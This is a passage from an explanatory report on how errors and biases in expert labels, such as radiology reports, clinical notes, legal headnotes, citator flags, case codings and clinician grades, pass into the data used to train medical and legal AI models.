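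Hegselmann and colleagues also scored models with ROUGE, using the doctors' summaries as references. LED, an older and smaller model trained on 80,140 of the doctors' summaries, scored highest, with 43.8 on ROUGE-1. Llama 2 scored 40.6, GPT-4 with five examples 38.8 and GPT-4 without examples 38.3. The two annotators then rated summaries of the 20 cases for relevance, consistency with the source, simplicity, fluency and coherence. This comparison used a version of LED trained on fewer summaries, and versions of the other models that had received improved examples. GPT-4's summaries were rated clearly higher than all the others on all five measures, including the doctors' own, and LED's ratings were much the same as the doctors'. LED had learned to write most like the doctors, which raised its ROUGE score even where it reproduced their faults.

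The study used one hospital's notes, 20 test cases and two annotators, both of whom were authors of the paper. Its narrow source probably inflates the count of 286, and it makes the doctors' summaries look less consistent than they were. This matters less for the training result, because the models had the same narrow source, so anything they wrote that was missing from it was a guess. Each expert took 12 to 18 minutes to annotate a summary, and GPT-4 found only about a fifth of the statements that the annotators had marked in the doctors' summaries. Adams and colleagues had earlier revised hospital summaries automatically on a much larger scale, covering 45,000 training examples.

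### Labels taken from reports

Models that classify images instead of writing reports usually learn from labels that a program has extracted from reports, as in CheXpert. ChestX-ray14, one of the first large collections, has 112,120 X-rays from a US government hospital with labels for 14 diseases. Rafferty and Rajan (2025) say in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* that the reports behind these labels are not public, so outsiders can't check the labels against them. If a report doesn't mention a disease, developers commonly treat the disease as absent.

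For Rafferty and Rajan's study, two radiologists reviewed a sample of the labels in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and often disagreed with them. Such labels can be wrong because the program that extracts them misread the report, or because the report does not describe everything in the image. Rafferty and Rajan give an example of the first kind of error from MIMIC-CXR. The doctor had ordered the X-ray to check for pneumonia, and the radiologist found nothing to suggest it, but the program labelled the image as showing pneumonia. A better program could have produced the right label from the same report.

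Even a better program can't recover what the radiologist left out of the report. To measure this problem, Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, had one group of radiologists label 1,000 chest X-rays from the images and another group label the same cases from the reports. With the image labels treated as correct, the report labels had an F1 score of only 0.69 for whether the X-ray showed anything abnormal and 0.17 for an enlarged heart. The group reading images found 121 enlarged hearts and the group reading reports found 37, with only about 13 cases in common. The reports mentioned fewer than half of the medical devices visible in the images, but nearly every device they mentioned was there.

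Most of the disagreements came from findings that called for no action. The radiologist who wrote the report had answered the doctor's question and left out old surgical staples, an elderly patient's worn spine, and anything that hadn't changed since the last scan. These omissions are reasonable in a report written for a doctor, but each becomes a false negative when a developer uses the report as a label.

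Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, found similar disagreement in CheXpert's 500 test cases. Five radiologists had labelled the images by majority vote, without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and another radiologist had labelled the Impressions without seeing the images. The average kappa over eight categories was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how uncertain labels were counted. Agreement was low partly because the radiologist reading the reports had instructions to mark only the most specific condition, so an enlarged heart didn't also count as a widening of the middle of the chest. Without the widening category, the average is between 0.36 and 0.48.

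The direction of the disagreement depended on the condition.

| Condition | Cases marked only from the image | Cases marked only from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 101 | 15 |
| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 75 | 31 |
| Tubes, pacemakers and other devices | 53 | 13 |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 26 | 49 |
| Fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) | 11 | 65 |
| Fracture | 3 | 21 |

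Intensive care patients have repeated X-rays, so an enlarged heart is often already known and radiologists don't keep mentioning it. They do keep reporting fluid, because they follow it from one scan to the next. A report may mention a "trace residual" effusion that the radiologist could recognise only by knowing where the fluid had been the day before. The five radiologists who saw only one image judged that there was too little fluid to count. They may have been wrong about the patient, but their label is fairer for a model that also sees only one image.

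Neither Olatunji and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues trained one image model on report labels and an otherwise identical one on image labels, so their results show that the labels contain errors but not how many of them a model learns. Still, some of these errors seem to follow a pattern that a model could learn. Jain and colleagues found that radiologists mention atelectasis less often in their reports when the image shows medical devices, and suggest that radiologists caring for very sick patients have more urgent things to report. Because tubes and wires are easy to see on an X-ray, a model trained on these labels could learn that a patient with tubes is less likely to have atelectasis, when the radiologist was only less likely to mention it.

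Jain and colleagues also tried to predict from a report's text what radiologists would see in the image. Labels taken directly from the reports had an average F1 score of 0.54 against the image labels, and their best system raised this to 0.68. Much of the gain came from the category affected by the labelling instructions. The score for an enlarged heart also rose, from 0.46 to 0.62, but edema went only from 0.53 to 0.54 and pleural effusion stayed at 0.65. A system can learn that a certain kind of report is likely to omit a finding, but it is harder to work out from a report whether the radiologist would have seen the fluid without the earlier scan.

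Labels taken from reports work better for some purposes. In *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports* (2020), specialists who had labelled more than 5,000 reports on brain MRI scans found that reports alone were very accurate for separating normal scans from abnormal ones. More detailed labels took much more work, and four neuroradiologists needed over six months to agree on a set of abnormalities and the rules for labelling them. Olatunji and colleagues' figure of 0.69 for the same yes-or-no question may be lower because it came from chest X-rays, which are often ambiguous. People disagree about borderline cases even when they look at the same image.

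### Wording that influences the next reader

A patient's history can also change what a radiologist reports. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work on framing bias, in which doctors draw different conclusions from the same image depending on how the history is presented. The history comes from other clinicians' notes, which may contain opinions about the patient as well as facts.

In *Do Words Matter?* (2018), Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues tested whether doubts expressed about a patient in a medical note affect its readers. They randomly gave 413 medical students and junior doctors one of two notes about a fictional man with sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain. Both notes contained the same medical facts, but one used neutral language and the other cast doubt on the patient and his pain. Readers of the second note had a more negative attitude towards him and chose less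 aggressive pain treatment.

This effect comes from reading a note, and models may be susceptible to it too. Yun and colleagues showed that spin in an abstract's wording can shift a model's judgement of a treatment without any change to the model's training. A disparaging note might sway a model in the same way, though a note about a person is a different kind of text from an abstract about a drug. A hospital could reduce this effect by editing the note before the model reads it.

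Training on notes creates a separate problem, because the bias can affect patients whose own notes are neutral. If doctors who read disparaging notes give less pain relief, their decisions enter the record, and a model trained to predict treatment learns from them. Deleting the offensive words would not correct those decisions. In *Write It Like You See It* (2022), Adam, Yang and colleagues found that models could identify patients' race from clinical notes stripped of explicit references to it. Human experts could not do this accurately. In a simulation, models trained on the edited notes still reproduced racial bias in treatment decisions. The simulation shows how biased records could affect a trained model, but it doesn't measure how often disparaging language has this effect in real hospitals.

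## What happens when legal headnotes and case codings are the supervision?

Developers have also trained models on legal headnotes, and a lawsuit between a publisher and a start-up revealed how one company did it. The evidence from law is otherwise weaker than the evidence from medicine. Researchers have measured how often legal editors disagree and have trained models on tens of thousands of headnotes, but nobody appears to have traced an error from a headnote into a trained model.

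### How editors write headnotes

Thomson Reuters runs the American legal database Westlaw, and its editors write headnotes according to detailed guidelines. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes these guidelines in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, an opinion for the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit. Editors must separate the point of law from the court's reasoning and from the facts, except facts essential to that point. They should keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible, or about 130 words. They generally follow the court's own language, but a headnote has to make sense to someone who doesn't have the opinion.

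A sentence in an opinion often depends on the paragraphs before it, so editors can't always follow the court's language and also make a headnote stand alone. When they can't, they have to bring in context from elsewhere. Thomson Reuters' 2024 court filing, *REDACTED Response of Thomson re Headnotes*, describes headnotes in which editors recontextualized, added to, adapted or combined the court's words. ROSS Intelligence, the start-up that Thomson Reuters was suing, had marked in red every word in each headnote that also appears in the opinion. Thomson Reuters objected that in one headnote the phrases "prima facie" and "trial court's role" came from different places.

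Copyright protects only original expression, so each side had a reason to argue as it did. Both could still be right about the text. An editor can build a headnote entirely from the court's words and get the law wrong, much as some news models copied words from an article and combined them into a false statement.

The length limit leaves room for conditions. The full rule in the earlier landlord example takes only 72 characters, including both of its conditions. But the guidelines exclude the court's reasoning, which a lawyer may need to judge whether a rule about landlords also applies to hotels. Other summary writers keep it. *ArgLegalSumm* (2022) uses 1,049 Canadian cases with summaries in which annotators marked the legal issues, the court's reasons and its conclusions. Such sentences are a small part of the opinions but dominate the summaries. A model trained on these summaries would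 learn to include the reasons that a model trained on Westlaw's headnotes would learn to omit.

American courts don't accept a headnote as a statement of the law. In *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906), one side relied on the headnote to an earlier Supreme Court case. The Court replied that a headnote is the work of the reporter, the official who publishes the decisions, and gives only the reporter's understanding of them. It added that this headnote had misinterpreted the scope of the earlier decision. The Court still cites the 1906 case in a notice on its official summaries, called syllabuses.

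### How ROSS turned headnotes into training labels

ROSS wanted to sell a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from about ten million court opinions, without writing any text itself. The system needed examples to learn which passages answer a question.

According to Montgomery-Reeves, ROSS hired LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions. The drafters, some of whom worked for a subcontractor, used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions because this was an easy way to frame them. They also graded the passages. A "great" passage answered the question completely, a "good" one mostly, a "topical" one somewhat and an "irrelevant" one not at all, and every memo needed at least one of each. Clicking on a Westlaw headnote takes the user to the passage it is based on,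 and the drafters' "great" passage was most often that one. ROSS then trained its system on the memos.

In the invented landlord case, Westlaw's editor would write "Landlords are liable for defects" and link it to the paragraph where the court states the rule. A drafter would turn the headnote into the question "Are landlords liable for defects?" and grade the linked paragraph "great". The drafter might then add a passage about a tenant's duty to report damage, graded "topical", and one about divorce, graded "irrelevant".

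| Judgement | Who made it | What it became in training |
|---|---|---|
| Which points in an opinion deserve a headnote | Westlaw's editors | The choice of questions |
| How to word each point | Westlaw's editors, then the drafters | The text of the question |
| Which passage the point rests on | Westlaw's editors | Usually the passage labelled "great" |
| Which other passages answer the question partly or not at all | The drafters | The labels "good", "topical" and "irrelevant" |

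The table applies only to memos that drafters based on headnotes. An expert for ROSS identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but differed significantly from the opinions. The trial judge compared the texts and concluded that for 2,243 of these, no reasonable juror could deny that the drafters had copied the headnote. For at least those memos, the model learned from questions in the editor's wording rather than the court's. The Third Circuit ruled on September 29, 2026 that copyright protects the headnotes and that ROSS's use of them to build a competing product was not fair use.

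ROSS's design limits the harm a bad headnote can do. If the editor leaves out the two conditions on a landlord's liability, the linked paragraph still contains them, and a user would see that paragraph. Unlike a model that writes headnotes, the search engine can't misstate the rule, but it can return the wrong passage, or miss a good one because its training included no questions of that kind.

The model could also learn to rely on shared words, because editors usually follow the court's language and a question based on a headnote is therefore likely to share many words with its "great" passage. That shortcut won't help with a question in everyday language, such as a tenant asking who pays when the ceiling falls in. The "topical" passages may have worked against this, because they would often share the question's vocabulary without answering it. Both problems are only suspected, since the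 courts had to decide whether ROSS copied the headnotes, not how well its search engine worked.

Like ROSS, Thomson Reuters used headnotes to train an AI search function, Westlaw's WestSearch Plus, so its editors' choices also influence what Westlaw's customers find.

### How much legal publishers disagree

A developer's choice of publisher can matter because editors at different publishers may choose different points for their headnotes or describe the same points differently. In *Surprising Differences*, Hook and Mattson (2017) compared the headnotes that Westlaw and its main competitor, LexisNexis, gave to the Supreme Court's written opinions from its 2009 term, and found that the two sets differed more than one might expect.

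Lexis takes the text of its headnotes directly from the opinion, whereas Westlaw's editors write theirs, according to *lexisnexis headnotes*, a Hunter's Query post on a law library blog. A Lexis headnote is therefore unlikely to misquote the court, but it can still mislead by omitting a sentence's context.

Both publishers also sort headnotes by topic, but accounts conflict on whether people or algorithms do this at Lexis. *The Case for Curation* (Mart, 2013) describes Westlaw's Key Number System, which dates from the nineteenth century, as the work of people. It says that Lexis relied mainly on algorithms when it began classifying its existing cases in 1999. But according to the blog post, a Lexis account manager said that editors choose the topics without any help from computers. Both accounts could be true if Lexis used algorithms for old cases and editors for new ones.

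These differences affect what lawyers find. For *The Relevance of Results Generated by Human Indexing and Computer Algorithms* (2010), Mart took ten pairs of matching headnotes from Lexis and Westlaw and used each headnote to search for more cases on the same point. Gallagher Law Library's *Harvesting Relevant Cases on Lexis and Westlaw* (2010) explains that Mart decided in advance what would count as relevant and then reviewed all the results. Searches from Westlaw's headnotes tended to return a higher share of relevant cases, but every Lexis search also found relevant cases that the matching Westlaw search had missed.

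In 2013 Mart repeated the comparison with 90 cases and again found that human classification had an advantage. She also tested citators, services that list the later cases citing a given case and flag those that weaken it. Westlaw's KeyCite and Lexis's Shepard's can each narrow the list to cases about the point in one headnote, and Mart describes this matching as algorithmic in both.

Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026) reports that the two citators' results for matching headnotes overlapped by only 33 percent. Of Shepard's results, 42 percent were relevant and missing from KeyCite's, while 31 percent of KeyCite's were relevant and missing from Shepard's. Filevine sells a competing citator and has an interest in making these two look bad, but Mart's own summary also describes the overlap as "not that large".

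Search engines differ as well. *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (2017) reports Mart's later comparison of six legal databases. According to Above the Law, a legal news site, on average 40 percent of the cases a database returned appeared in none of the other five, and just under 7 percent appeared in all six. A developer who used one database's results as relevance labels would therefore mark as irrelevant many relevant cases that the database had not returned.

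Paul Hellyer, a law librarian, studied the more consequential judgement of whether a later case has weakened an earlier one. For a 2018 study, he took 73 decisions by a federal appeals court and collected 357 later citations that at least one of three citators (the third was Bloomberg's BCite) had marked as negative. LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019) reports that all three agreed there was negative treatment in only 53 of the 357 citations. They agreed on the kind of negative treatment in 40, or 11 percent of the 357.

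Hellyer then read the opinions himself and judged that Shepard's and KeyCite had each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative citations, and BCite more than two thirds. His sample makes agreement look worse than it is across all citations, because it excludes every case in which all three citators correctly found nothing negative. It also excludes negative citations that all three missed, so their true error rates may be higher. Some of Hellyer's own readings could be wrong, but where two citators contradict each other, at least one must be wrong or the question must be open to interpretation. None of the citators marked any of these citations as uncertain.

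The worst errors came from interpretation. LLRX reports that all three citators had more trouble with editorial analysis of what a citation means than with finding the citing cases. The US Supreme Court later overruled four of the cases in Hellyer's sample. Each citator mislabelled at least one of them, and one mislabelled three. Hellyer found that such mistakes could lead to errors in the labels of other cases.

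A model trained on these labels to judge whether a case is still good law could reproduce such errors, particularly those that follow a pattern. The citations that the citators missed entirely were in unpublished opinions, which courts issue without intending them as full precedents. A model could learn from enough of these gaps that an unpublished opinion hardly ever counts against an earlier case. None of these studies trained a model to test this.

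### Models trained to write headnotes

Researchers in several countries have used headnotes and syllabuses as targets for summarising models, often with doubts about their quality but with nothing else available on the same scale. *Incorporating Domain Knowledge for Extractive Summarization of Legal Case Documents* (2021) tests programs on 50 Indian Supreme Court cases in which legal experts had labelled every sentence by its role. Fifty cases were far too few for training, so the paper uses 7,100 others, downloaded with their headnotes. It describes this as a trade-off between quantity and quality, because a method that needs a lot of training data may have to learn from worse summaries than it is meant to produce.

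Lawyers may also want different things from a summary, as *Legal Case Document Summarization* (2022) notes. The paper built collections of cases from the Indian and UK Supreme Courts. Two law graduates therefore labelled 9,380 sentences from 50 Indian cases as facts, arguments, statutes, precedents, the ratio (the reasoning that makes a decision binding) or the final ruling, so that a summary could cover each part adequately.

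Collections also differ greatly in how much their writers leave out. *RELexED* (2025) reports that US Supreme Court syllabuses in the SuperSCOTUS collection have about a sixth as many tokens as the majority opinions. The summaries in CivilSum, a collection of 23,350 Indian decisions, are about a twentieth as long as the decisions. A model trained on SuperSCOTUS would keep far more detail than one trained on CivilSum.

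SuperSCOTUS gives the model only the majority opinion as its source. A syllabus normally ends by listing which justices joined the opinion and which wrote separately, and most of that isn't in the majority opinion. Unless developers remove these lines from the targets, a model could learn to guess how the justices voted, just as the X-ray models learned to refer to scans they had never seen.

Syllabuses also omit things that ordinary readers need. *Translating Legalese* (2023) used GPT-4 to rewrite syllabuses for the public. The syllabuses did not always explain in general terms what a case was about, although the opinions usually did. The researchers had to ask GPT-4 to add this overview because readers would not have understood the case without it.

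The most detailed test comes from Switzerland, where clerks and judges write the headnotes of the Federal Supreme Court's leading decisions. In *Unlocking Legal Knowledge*, Rolshoven, Rasiah and colleagues (2024) collected about 20,000 decisions with headnotes in German, French and Italian. On average, a decision is 26 times as long as its headnote. About 90 percent of the words in the headnotes also occur in the decisions, but only about 30 percent of four-word sequences do, so the writers mostly rearrange the court's words.

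They fine-tuned several small models on headnotes from 1954 to 2021 and tested them on decisions from 2023 and 2024. They also gave larger models a single example in the prompt. Another model, DeepSeek V3, then compared each generated headnote with the official one for accuracy, completeness, clarity, references to legal articles and references to the relevant parts of the decision. The table gives its combined score out of 100, along with two ROUGE scores.

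| Model | Preparation | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Fine-tuned on headnotes | 20.0 | 28.0 | 31.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | One example | 19.2 | 27.7 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4o | One example | 18.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | One example | 16.0 | 21.0 | 42.3 |

The fine-tuned model came closest to the official wording, but the judge scored all three larger models higher. Much of that gap could be due to size, since larger versions of Qwen did better than smaller ones, with scores rising from 5.8 to 31.4. Fine-tuning substantially raised the small models' scores from the judge, so the gap doesn't show that training on headnotes made Qwen worse. The larger models weren't good either. DeepSeek-R1's score corresponds to an average rating of about 1.85 on a scale from 1 (major flaws) to 3 (a close match). All of these models are now old, and newer ones would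 probably do better.

Rolshoven and colleagues trusted the official headnotes enough to judge the models' headnotes against them without using the decisions. Two professional lawyers, both co-authors, rated 189 of the models' headnotes this way, against 63 official ones. Their ratings therefore measure how closely the models' headnotes matched the official ones, not whether they were faithful to the decisions. A third lawyer read the full decisions, but only for six samples.

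The headnotes from the test years were also shorter relative to their decisions than the older headnotes were, so a model that had learned perfectly from nearly 70 years of headnotes would tend to write headnotes that are too long by the court's current standard.

Heddaya and colleagues (2024) released CaseSumm, which contains about 25,600 US Supreme Court opinions and syllabuses going back to 1815. They compared automatic scores for model-written summaries with the judgements of legal experts. Mistral 7B, a small open model, beat larger models on most automatic metrics and produced text that resembled a syllabus. However, the experts found unsupported statements in its summaries and consistently ranked GPT-4's higher. Errors in the models' summaries included wrong citations of earlier cases and misstated facts.

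CaseSumm is the better evidence of how lawyers judge such summaries because the experts checked for errors as well as resemblance, but it doesn't show where the errors came from.

### Case codes that depend on the outcome

Legal researchers also reduce cases to codes, which can become training labels. Some use Westlaw's classification to code cases. *Using the West Key Number System* (Silverstein, 2016) proposes it as a way to collect and code cases for research and demonstrates the method in a study of how courts interpret contracts.

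Such codes have the limits of the scheme they come from. In *The Universe of Thinkable Thoughts versus the Facts of Empirical Research*, Custer (2010) discusses Dan Dabney's defence of the Key Number System. Dabney conceded that an idea without a heading in the system becomes "an unthinkable thought", but he considered this a reasonable tradeoff for order and argued that the headings follow the cases. Custer replied that people still decide which ideas get a heading. They also disagreed about where to file a case in which a buyer's new dog turns out to have mange. Dabney would look under sales and warranties, while Custer thought first of dogs and found relevant cases under animals. A model trained to predict key numbers would learn the classifier's choice in such cases, and it could not propose a heading that the system lacks.

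A more serious problem arises when the person who assigns a code already knows who won. The Supreme Court Database, which political scientists use widely, records whether each decision was liberal or conservative. That label depends partly on the issue under which coders file the case. Suppose a worker wins a claim that a union violated her right to free speech. The decision counts as liberal if the coder files it under free speech, but as conservative if the coder files it under unions, because the union lost.

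Harvey and Woodruff (2013) found evidence of confirmation bias in these codes, the tendency to interpret information to fit what one already expects. The choice of issue appeared to depend partly on the outcome and on the Court's known political leaning. Coders who expect a conservative Court to make conservative decisions may file an ambiguous case under the issue that makes its result count as conservative.

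This error would be systematic, so a model trained to predict the direction of decisions would make the Court look more consistent than it was. Its accuracy on other cases from the same database would still look good, because the same bias affects the test labels. Harvey and Woodruff showed a fault in the expert coding, but they did not show that a trained model had reproduced it.

The input can also depend on the outcome. Many researchers have trained models to predict a court's decision from the section of the judgment that sets out the facts. But judges write that section once they know how they will decide the case, so they include the facts that support their decision and may leave out others. In the landlord case, a judge who ruled against the tenant would have to mention that she hid the defect, while a judge who ruled for her on other grounds might not.

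Medvedeva and McBride (2023) reviewed more than 150 papers on predicting judgments and concluded that only about 7 percent actually tried to predict court decisions. In most of the others, the models used material that was not available before the decision. Such a model may do well by picking up how judges describe facts after reaching a conclusion. A lawyer who gives it a client's story before the trial can't supply those clues. This is the reverse of the hidden context in radiology, because here the model gets information in training that it won't have in use.

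Clerks' records contain more ordinary mistakes. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) presents a model of how court cases develop, trained on notes that clerks enter by hand during proceedings. A program identifies events by searching the notes for set phrases. If a clerk describes an event in words the program doesn't recognise, the training data treats the event as if it had not taken place. The test data has the same gap, so a model that learned to miss such events would be marked correct. The researchers say the records also contain an unknown number of miscoded charges and entries filed under the wrong case. They had no independent record to check against, so nobody can say how many of these errors the model learned.

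### The search for an inherited error

No published study appears to have trained one model on faulty headnotes and another on corrected ones, as the radiology experiments did with their targets. A few studies have run similar experiments with other kinds of legal text.

*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) concerns French court decisions in which judges apply an article of law without naming it. Experts labelled passages to show which article the court was using, and a group of models learned from their labels. The researchers examined 66 passages in which the models wrongly reported a match. In 37 of them, the article's language appeared, often in a contract or in one side's claim, but the court had not applied the article. In another 28, the models had found the right area of law but the wrong rule. The experts had disagreed about 45 of the 66 passages.

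This fits with models having trouble where the experts do, but it doesn't show that the models learned the experts' mistakes. A passage that quotes a law without applying it is confusing for anyone, so the experts and the models may have gotten such passages wrong independently.

When the European Union finds a mistake in a published law, it issues a separate correction and leaves the original unchanged. The French version of one directive, for example, required companies to keep certain records for at least one year, when it should have been two. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched for such mistakes in EurlexResources, a public collection of EU laws for training models. Of the 2,082 corrected passages that the search could test, 1,989 (95.5 percent) were still there in their original, wrong form.

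Gracia then asked five models 59 questions about serious errors of this kind, without giving them any documents. In most answers, the models gave neither version. When they did commit to one, it was the wrong one in 57 of 127 answers, or 45 percent. On a rule about testing plastics that touch food, all five gave the outdated version. But 45 percent is close to what a model would get by guessing between the two versions, so the figure alone doesn't show that the models had learned the errors. (An AI model wrote the questions and judged the answers, and a law student checked only a few examples.)

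Gracia also ran a more direct test, comparing a model trained on a large legal collection that includes EurlexResources with the general model it was built from. If the legal model had learned the collection's errors, it should have given the wrong version in a pair the higher probability more often than the general model did. It did so in 53.0 percent of 1,602 pairs, compared with 54.6 percent for the general model. The difference was in the opposite direction from Gracia's prediction and small enough to be due to chance.

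The errors were in the training data, but Gracia could not show that they had affected the model, possibly because a wrong number in one directive is a random error. A systematic error, such as a habit shared by many headnotes, might have a larger effect. To test that, researchers would first need legal labels with known errors. Hellyer's data on citators, available from him on request, would be a small start.

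## What does a model learn when experts disagree or share a bias?

Medicine offers better evidence than law on how disputed labels affect a model, because researchers have often asked several doctors to label the same cases. A label is a grade or diagnosis that reduces a case to one word or letter, such as "moderate" or "E". A written summary with a doubtful conclusion may still include facts that let a reader question it, but a label doesn't include them. Developers have to decide what to train on when two doctors disagree, and they can't detect a mistake from the labels alone when both doctors make the same one.

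### Measuring agreement

Suppose two doctors examine the same 100 patients and decide who has a disease.

| | Doctor B: disease | Doctor B: no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: disease | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Doctor A: no disease | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 patients, but most of that agreement means little because the disease is rare. If each doctor had handed out ten diagnoses at random, both would say "disease" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of patients and "no disease" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent, so they would agree on 82 percent. Kappa measures how far they got from this chance level towards full agreement:

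kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

If each doctor had found the disease in half the patients and they still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.80. Kappas for a rare and a common disease are therefore hard to compare. A negative kappa means the doctors agreed less often than they would by chance.

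Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. Both measure only whether annotators use the labels in the same way, so two doctors who make all the same mistakes have a kappa of 1.

### Eleven consultants, eleven models

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used grades from 11 intensive-care consultants (senior doctors) at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant had graded the same 60 patient records on a scale from A (fairly stable) to E (severely unstable). A record was a snapshot of six values, including heart rate, blood pressure and the doses of two drugs that support the circulation. Agreement between the consultants, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.383.

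The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades. On Glasgow records held back from training, the models matched their own consultants' grades in 50 to 77 percent of cases. All 11 models then graded 2,600 records from a Swiss hospital. The average kappa between two models was 0.255, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Whether a model graded a patient as stable depended heavily on which consultant's grades it was trained on.

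Two of the consultants had different grading habits, and the models trained on their grades picked them up. The first consultant gave an E to 10 percent of the Glasgow records and a C to 3 percent, while the second gave an E to under 2 percent and a C to 37 percent. On the Swiss records, the first consultant's model gave an E to 11.2 percent and a C to 1.4 percent, while the second's gave an E to 1.5 percent and a C to 12.5 percent. Both sets of grades were among the easiest for a model to learn, so the consultants probably followed consistent but different rules. The models were trained on the same records with the same method, so the difference between them must come mainly from the grades.

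The study can't distinguish such rules from slips, because no consultant graded the same record twice. It also had only sixty records, so the second consultant's "under 2 percent" was a single record, and a model can hardly learn what an E means from one example.

Sylolypavan and colleagues also tested whether combining the grades would help. The Swiss records came from the last hour before a patient either left intensive care alive or died, with 1,300 of each. The researchers counted A as the right answer for patients who left and E for those who died. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.254, which here is roughly the share of right answers. A model trained on the majority vote of only those consultants whose own models had matched their grades in more than 70 percent of cases scored 0.438, better than nearly all the individual models.

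The researchers conclude that developers should check whether a model can learn each expert's labels before combining them. The evidence for this is thin. Even the better vote scored lower than a program that graded every patient A, which would have scored 0.50. Learnable labels can also be useless, since a model could perfectly learn the labels of a consultant who graded everyone C. Two of the most learnable consultants also had the models that graded patients A most readily, which helped on half of the test cases. In a second test, which used five hours of readings per patient, the correlation between learnability and accuracy was 0.64 with one set of cut-offs for converting grades into predictions and −0.51 with another.

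Discharge and death are also a crude test of severity grades. As the researchers say, not every patient graded A leaves within the hour, and many who merit an E on arrival survive. A model that gave a B to someone about to move to an ordinary ward was arguably right, but its answer was counted as wrong. The low agreement between the models doesn't depend on this test, since agreement can be measured without knowing the correct answers.

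### What a discussion finds that a vote misses

Doctors can also settle disagreements by reviewing the case together. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared this process, called adjudication, with voting in the grading of diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can lead to blindness. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 photographs on a five-step scale, then discussed each one they had graded differently until all three agreed.

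After discussion, the specialists raised the majority's grade for 97 photographs and lowered it for 16. The agreed grades put 210 photographs at moderate or worse disease. Individual specialists had missed 18 to 26 percent of these, and their majority vote had missed 12 percent. Voting removed some individual errors, but most of the remaining ones were grades that were too low, because two specialists can easily overlook the same faint sign. When Krause and colleagues examined the votes of three general ophthalmologists, the most common reason for a wrong grade was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel.

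*Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* reports a similar problem with marking individual lesions. On average, more than a third of the lesions were marked by only one of the three senior specialists. A majority vote would delete all of these, including any that were real.

The agreed grades may contain errors too. The specialists had no independent examination of the eye to check the grades against, and a persuasive specialist can convince the others to accept a wrong grade.

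The experiment also didn't test whether adjudicated labels make better training targets. The 1.67 million training photographs kept their ordinary grades. The researchers adjudicated 3,737 others, equal to 0.22 percent of the training set, and used them only to choose settings such as image resolution. The final model did better than an older one, but it also had more training images and a newer design.

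The adjudicated grades did help the developers see which settings worked. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. For detecting mild or worse disease, sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when the adjudicated grades were the standard. With the majority vote as the standard, the gain was under 1 percent. In the older model's images, a microaneurysm could be as small as one pixel. Sharper images let a model find more of them, but this raised its AUC only slightly when the standard was a majority vote that had often missed them too.

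### Consistent and inconsistent distortion

In real labels, it is hard to tell errors that follow a rule from errors that vary. In *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning*, Büttner, Schneider and colleagues (2023) created both kinds on purpose. One dentist drew tight boxes around calculus (hardened plaque) on dental X-rays, and another checked them. The researchers then enlarged or shrank every box by the same factor. In a separate experiment, they imitated three annotators with different habits by leaving a third of the boxes unchanged, making a third too large and making a third too small. They trained the same type of detection model on each version.

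| Boxes used in training | Boxes used in the test | Score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | 0.77 |
| All twice the true area | Accurate | 0.24 |
| All enlarged, up to 60 times the true area | Enlarged by the same factor | No significant drop |
| One third accurate, one third 30% too large, one third 30% too small | Accurate | 0.76 |
| One third accurate, one third 20% too large, one third 20% too small | Distorted in the same way | 0.74 |

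The model trained on doubled boxes learned where the calculus was, but it also learned to draw its boxes too big. The mixed errors largely cancelled out. When the researchers analysed which parts of an image influenced a model's predictions, calculus still mattered most, even after training on boxes 100 times too large.

The fall to 0.24 looks worse than it is. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. A perfectly centred box of twice the right size only just passes, so any further error makes it fail. The table's comparison is also uneven, because the consistent error is 100 percent while the mixed errors are 30 percent or less. But making every box just 20 percent too small also significantly lowered the score on accurate test boxes.

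### Biases that experts share

Voting works well when experts make their mistakes independently. If each doctor independently gets 20 percent of yes-or-no cases wrong, the majority of three doctors is wrong in 10.4 percent of cases and the majority of 11 in 1.2 percent. But if a textbook rule leads every doctor to the same wrong answer for one kind of patient, a vote among a thousand doctors would still get all of those patients wrong. The labels would also look more trustworthy, because kappa counts shared errors as agreement.

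For example, radiologists use knee X-rays to grade osteoarthritis, a disease that damages the joint, on a scale from 0 to 4 developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Their pain might have more causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the scale might overlook damage inside it.

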